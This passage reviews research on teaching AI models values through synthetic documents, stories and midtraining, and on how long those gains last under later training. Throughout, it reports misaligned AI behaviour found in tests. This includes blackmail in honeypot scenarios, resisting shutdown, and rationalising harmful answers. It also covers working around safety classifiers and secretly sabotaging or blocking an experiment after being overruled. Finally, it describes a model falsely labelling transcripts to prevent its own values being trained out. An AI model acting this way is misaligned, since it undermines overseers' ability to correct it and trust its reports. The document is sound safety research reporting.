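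The team also generated fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Many narrate how the character sets boundaries or copes with criticism in ordinary hard conversations. None of them targets blackmail. Documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the collection reached about 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

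The 65% comes from one test on a base model with only light chat training, whereas the earlier 22% is an average of three tests on a finished Sonnet 4. The 19% here is unrelated to the 19% for unrevised advice.

Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to absorbing facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that assistants make things up. Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. That could mean they had absorbed its values, but the models also differed in how much of the material they had trained on, and more training would both improve recall and reduce blackmail.

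The training didn't entirely connect the model with the character it had read about. Models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. By the definition of a preference used here, the model has to choose what Claude would choose, not just know what that is.

### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

Producing a finished assistant takes much more reinforcement learning, which could undo the effects of this earlier training. To test this, the team prepared four versions of a small model. One had only ordinary chat and agent training. The other three trained first on the constitutional documents, and then one trained on ordinary transcripts, one on examples of harmless conduct, and one on answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness.

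The models trained on documents started ahead on the honeypots, the constitution questions and a lighter version of the broad assessment, and they stayed ahead during reinforcement learning, which added to the gains. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' factual recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about their values, and Kutasov and colleagues can't explain why. But this was a favourable test, because the reward encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

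Another experiment changed the simulated environments, most of which contained little besides a harmful request from a user. The team kept the users' messages but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Misconduct on the honeypots still fell faster during training. This fits the diagnosis that Claude 4's safety training had been too narrow, because the mere presence of tools makes a chat look more like an agent's work. But the improvement was small, and some of it may have come from the new prompts rather than the tools.

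### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), including several of the same Anthropic researchers, developed a related method for open models called Model Spec Midtraining. A model first trains on synthetic documents about a specification of its intended behaviour, then on example conversations that follow the specification. The documents are meant to determine which motive the model learns, because the conversations alone may be consistent with several.

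The method's creators compared a specification that only listed rules with one that also explained the values behind them. According to the summary in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) tested how durable the results are. It used two released versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, both trained on a philosophy that emphasises impermanence. The philosophy was meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself by, for example, letting someone die or copying itself elsewhere. One version was trained on documents and then conversations, and the other on conversations only.

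They then continued training both versions on harmless, unrelated examples that Qwen3 had answered itself. At the worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, and the version with documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

Training on the conversations also made the model worse at difficult science questions, apparently because the replies were written by Claude, which reasons differently from Qwen3. Mixing in Qwen3's own answers to ordinary requests from the start of training prevented most of the damage and kept the good behaviour. Training on the same answers afterwards repaired the damage but weakened the good behaviour.

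### Whether the reasons did the work

Anthropic's better datasets differed from the worse ones in several ways, so something other than the reasons, such as longer replies, could explain the results. A model that has learned to write out its options before acting may notice a better one, whatever its values. After training on advice, Claude went through five options in the blackmail test before deciding to let the company wipe it. The team repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, but the replies could still differ in length.

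De la Fuente and Conmy show how much an irrelevant sentence can affect a model's behavior. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects and counted how often it still boxed its answer.

| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
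| With a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence recovered more than half of the gain, and the researchers don't know why. Other filler sentences did less, down to 21.5%. The stated policy still worked best by a wide margin, but it gave a rule without justifying it. A model that writes "I always box my answer" tends to go on to box it, which is a much simpler effect than understanding why blackmail is wrong.

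Anthropic's other experiments used fuller explanations. Models showed more concern for animals when the training replies explained why animal suffering matters. They resisted shutdown most when the replies explained at length what would be lost if the model stopped running. If that result holds generally, giving reasons strengthens bad behaviour as well as good.

Another possible explanation is that Claude's carefully edited writing improves a model whatever the subject. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, provide the best evidence against this. They had Claude Opus 5 produce two collections of advice and stories by nearly identical steps, each with about 18,000 documents of similar length. One followed Claude's constitution, and the other followed a handbook on careful work with no ethical content. They used each collection to train small add-ons for open models of up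 to 8 billion parameters.

The constitutional add-ons made the models better at resisting attempts to get harmful help, while the handbook add-ons made them worse. The constitutional add-ons also almost stopped the models from leaking embarrassing information in a test like Anthropic's. So the ethical content mattered, not just the quality and length of the writing. The strongest version, which subtracted the handbook's effect from the constitution's, also made the models refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. Both collections presumably explained their advice, so the comparison doesn't show whether ethical examples without explanations would have worked as well.

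The advice data may also have worked because it is closely related in theme to the honeypots used as the test, which is easy to miss because the format is so different. The appendix to *Teaching Claude Why* explains that, to create the data, Claude first read a summary of the behaviour the team was worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests. It then chose principles from the constitution that seemed relevant. The general documents and stories are better evidence of broad generalisation, but their effect was weaker.

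### When later training pulls the other way

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also say that they can't fully explain their results, that the honeypots cover few situations, and that the methods may work differently in larger models or at other companies. Outside researchers have since tested several of these limitations.

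Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping office where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trade runs. It can follow a charter that shares work fairly, or pick the cheapest crews to maximise profit. They trained models on documents describing dispatchers with one motive or the other, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. They then tested the models on cases where the two motives lead to different choices. In a second version, 2% of the examples favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents.

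| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it, all examples ambiguous | Choices that follow it, 2% of examples opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column supports Anthropic's approach, since the documents settled a question that the examples left open. The second column shows that just 164 examples can override 190 million tokens of documents. A developer might not notice the override, because both charter models still knew the charter and endorsed it about equally when asked.

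The documents also helped only partly with rules that the examples never demonstrated. Obedience to two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the larger of two models and from 26% to 37% in the smaller. Obedience rose less when the documents described those rules without showing anyone following them, so part of the documents' effect seems to come from the demonstrations they contain. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training was supervised, but by only 8 when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

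This setting is artificial, and most results come from one run each. But real training data contains contradictory examples, and few developers could be sure of keeping them below 2%.

Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when reinforcement learning directly rewards a model for breaking its rules. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach a constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models taught a constitution. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared.

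Training on the constitution did change how the models justified harmful answers. 92% of these answers included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% of the original model's harmful answers. This is an uncomfortable result for an approach that teaches models to give reasons, although a monitor that reads the reasoning could detect the excuses.

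Anthropic also compared a constitution of bare rules with one that gave reasons, and found little difference. But the reasons were odd. For instance, the rule against harm was justified by America's need for the world to trust its AI. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a sincere explanation of why harm is bad would help. Each constitution also had only one training run.

Some good behaviour survived training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original on quite different written tasks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's gains lasted through reinforcement learning because its rewards didn't favour the opposite behaviour. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models first learned from 614 honest examples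 of persuasion and then trained with a reward only for succeeding, and it concludes that the honest examples gave brittle protection.

### Mixed results from other documents

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding positive writing about AI to a model's original training text improved its behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through later training. OpenAI got the weaker results mentioned earlier when it trained a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of that project's documents. After reasoning training, models trained on documents about badly behaved AIs mostly scored about the same as those trained on documents about well-behaved ones. On the chat tests, both did as well as or better than a model trained on neither, perhaps because any discussion of AI behaviour made the subject more salient.

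In the blackmail test, one of two exceptions among the chat tests, the good examples helped more than the bad ones. Unlike Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI's used documents about invented AIs making single choices, without a detailed account of the model's own intended character, and no safety training followed. The two results are compatible if documents mainly strengthen safety training that a model also receives in other forms.

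OpenAI has had more success with direct rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects not used in training, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

### What later Claude models do

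Anthropic says that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests, The Jerusalem Post reports. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good behaviour, because Anthropic had trained the model on the simulated dilemmas. Its system card, quoted by Willison (2025), withheld the full results because the model's responses often described the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic didn't trust the scores to predict what it would do in a real emergency. Opus 4.8's responses raised the possibility of a test more often than those of other recent models, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

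The published dilemmas have also become too easy for many models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that no model clearly chose the harmful action in 48 attempts at the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. It recommends harder, less widely known tests.

The system cards are mostly reassuring. Anthropic judged Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the new training, broadly well aligned, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. But *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on a later card, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers to finish a task, which is closer to the reward hacking that Kutasov and colleagues didn't expect to prevent.

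Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in Claude and other models. In one simulation, project leaders have overruled an agent's objection to an AI experiment. Claude models never sabotaged the experiment secretly, but they often blocked or changed it without permission and told the team afterwards. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had refined the scenarios until they produced failures, so these figures don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

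A more controlled experiment suggests that strong values can themselves lead a model to give false labels. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train the behaviour out of future models, Opus 4.8 falsely labelled them "compliant" 74% of the time. When the prompt said that the "compliant" transcripts would be used for this instead, it gave the false label 3% of the time.

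Opus 4.8 defended conduct that many people would admire, but it did so by misleading the people who had asked for the label. That is the opposite of the deference that Harms wants to train. Lynch and colleagues had no comparison version of Claude without Anthropic's newer training, so the experiment can't show whether teaching the reasons for good conduct contributed to this behavior. When they added an option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, but several still gave the false label, from 4% of the time for Mythos Preview to 27% for Sonnet 4.6.
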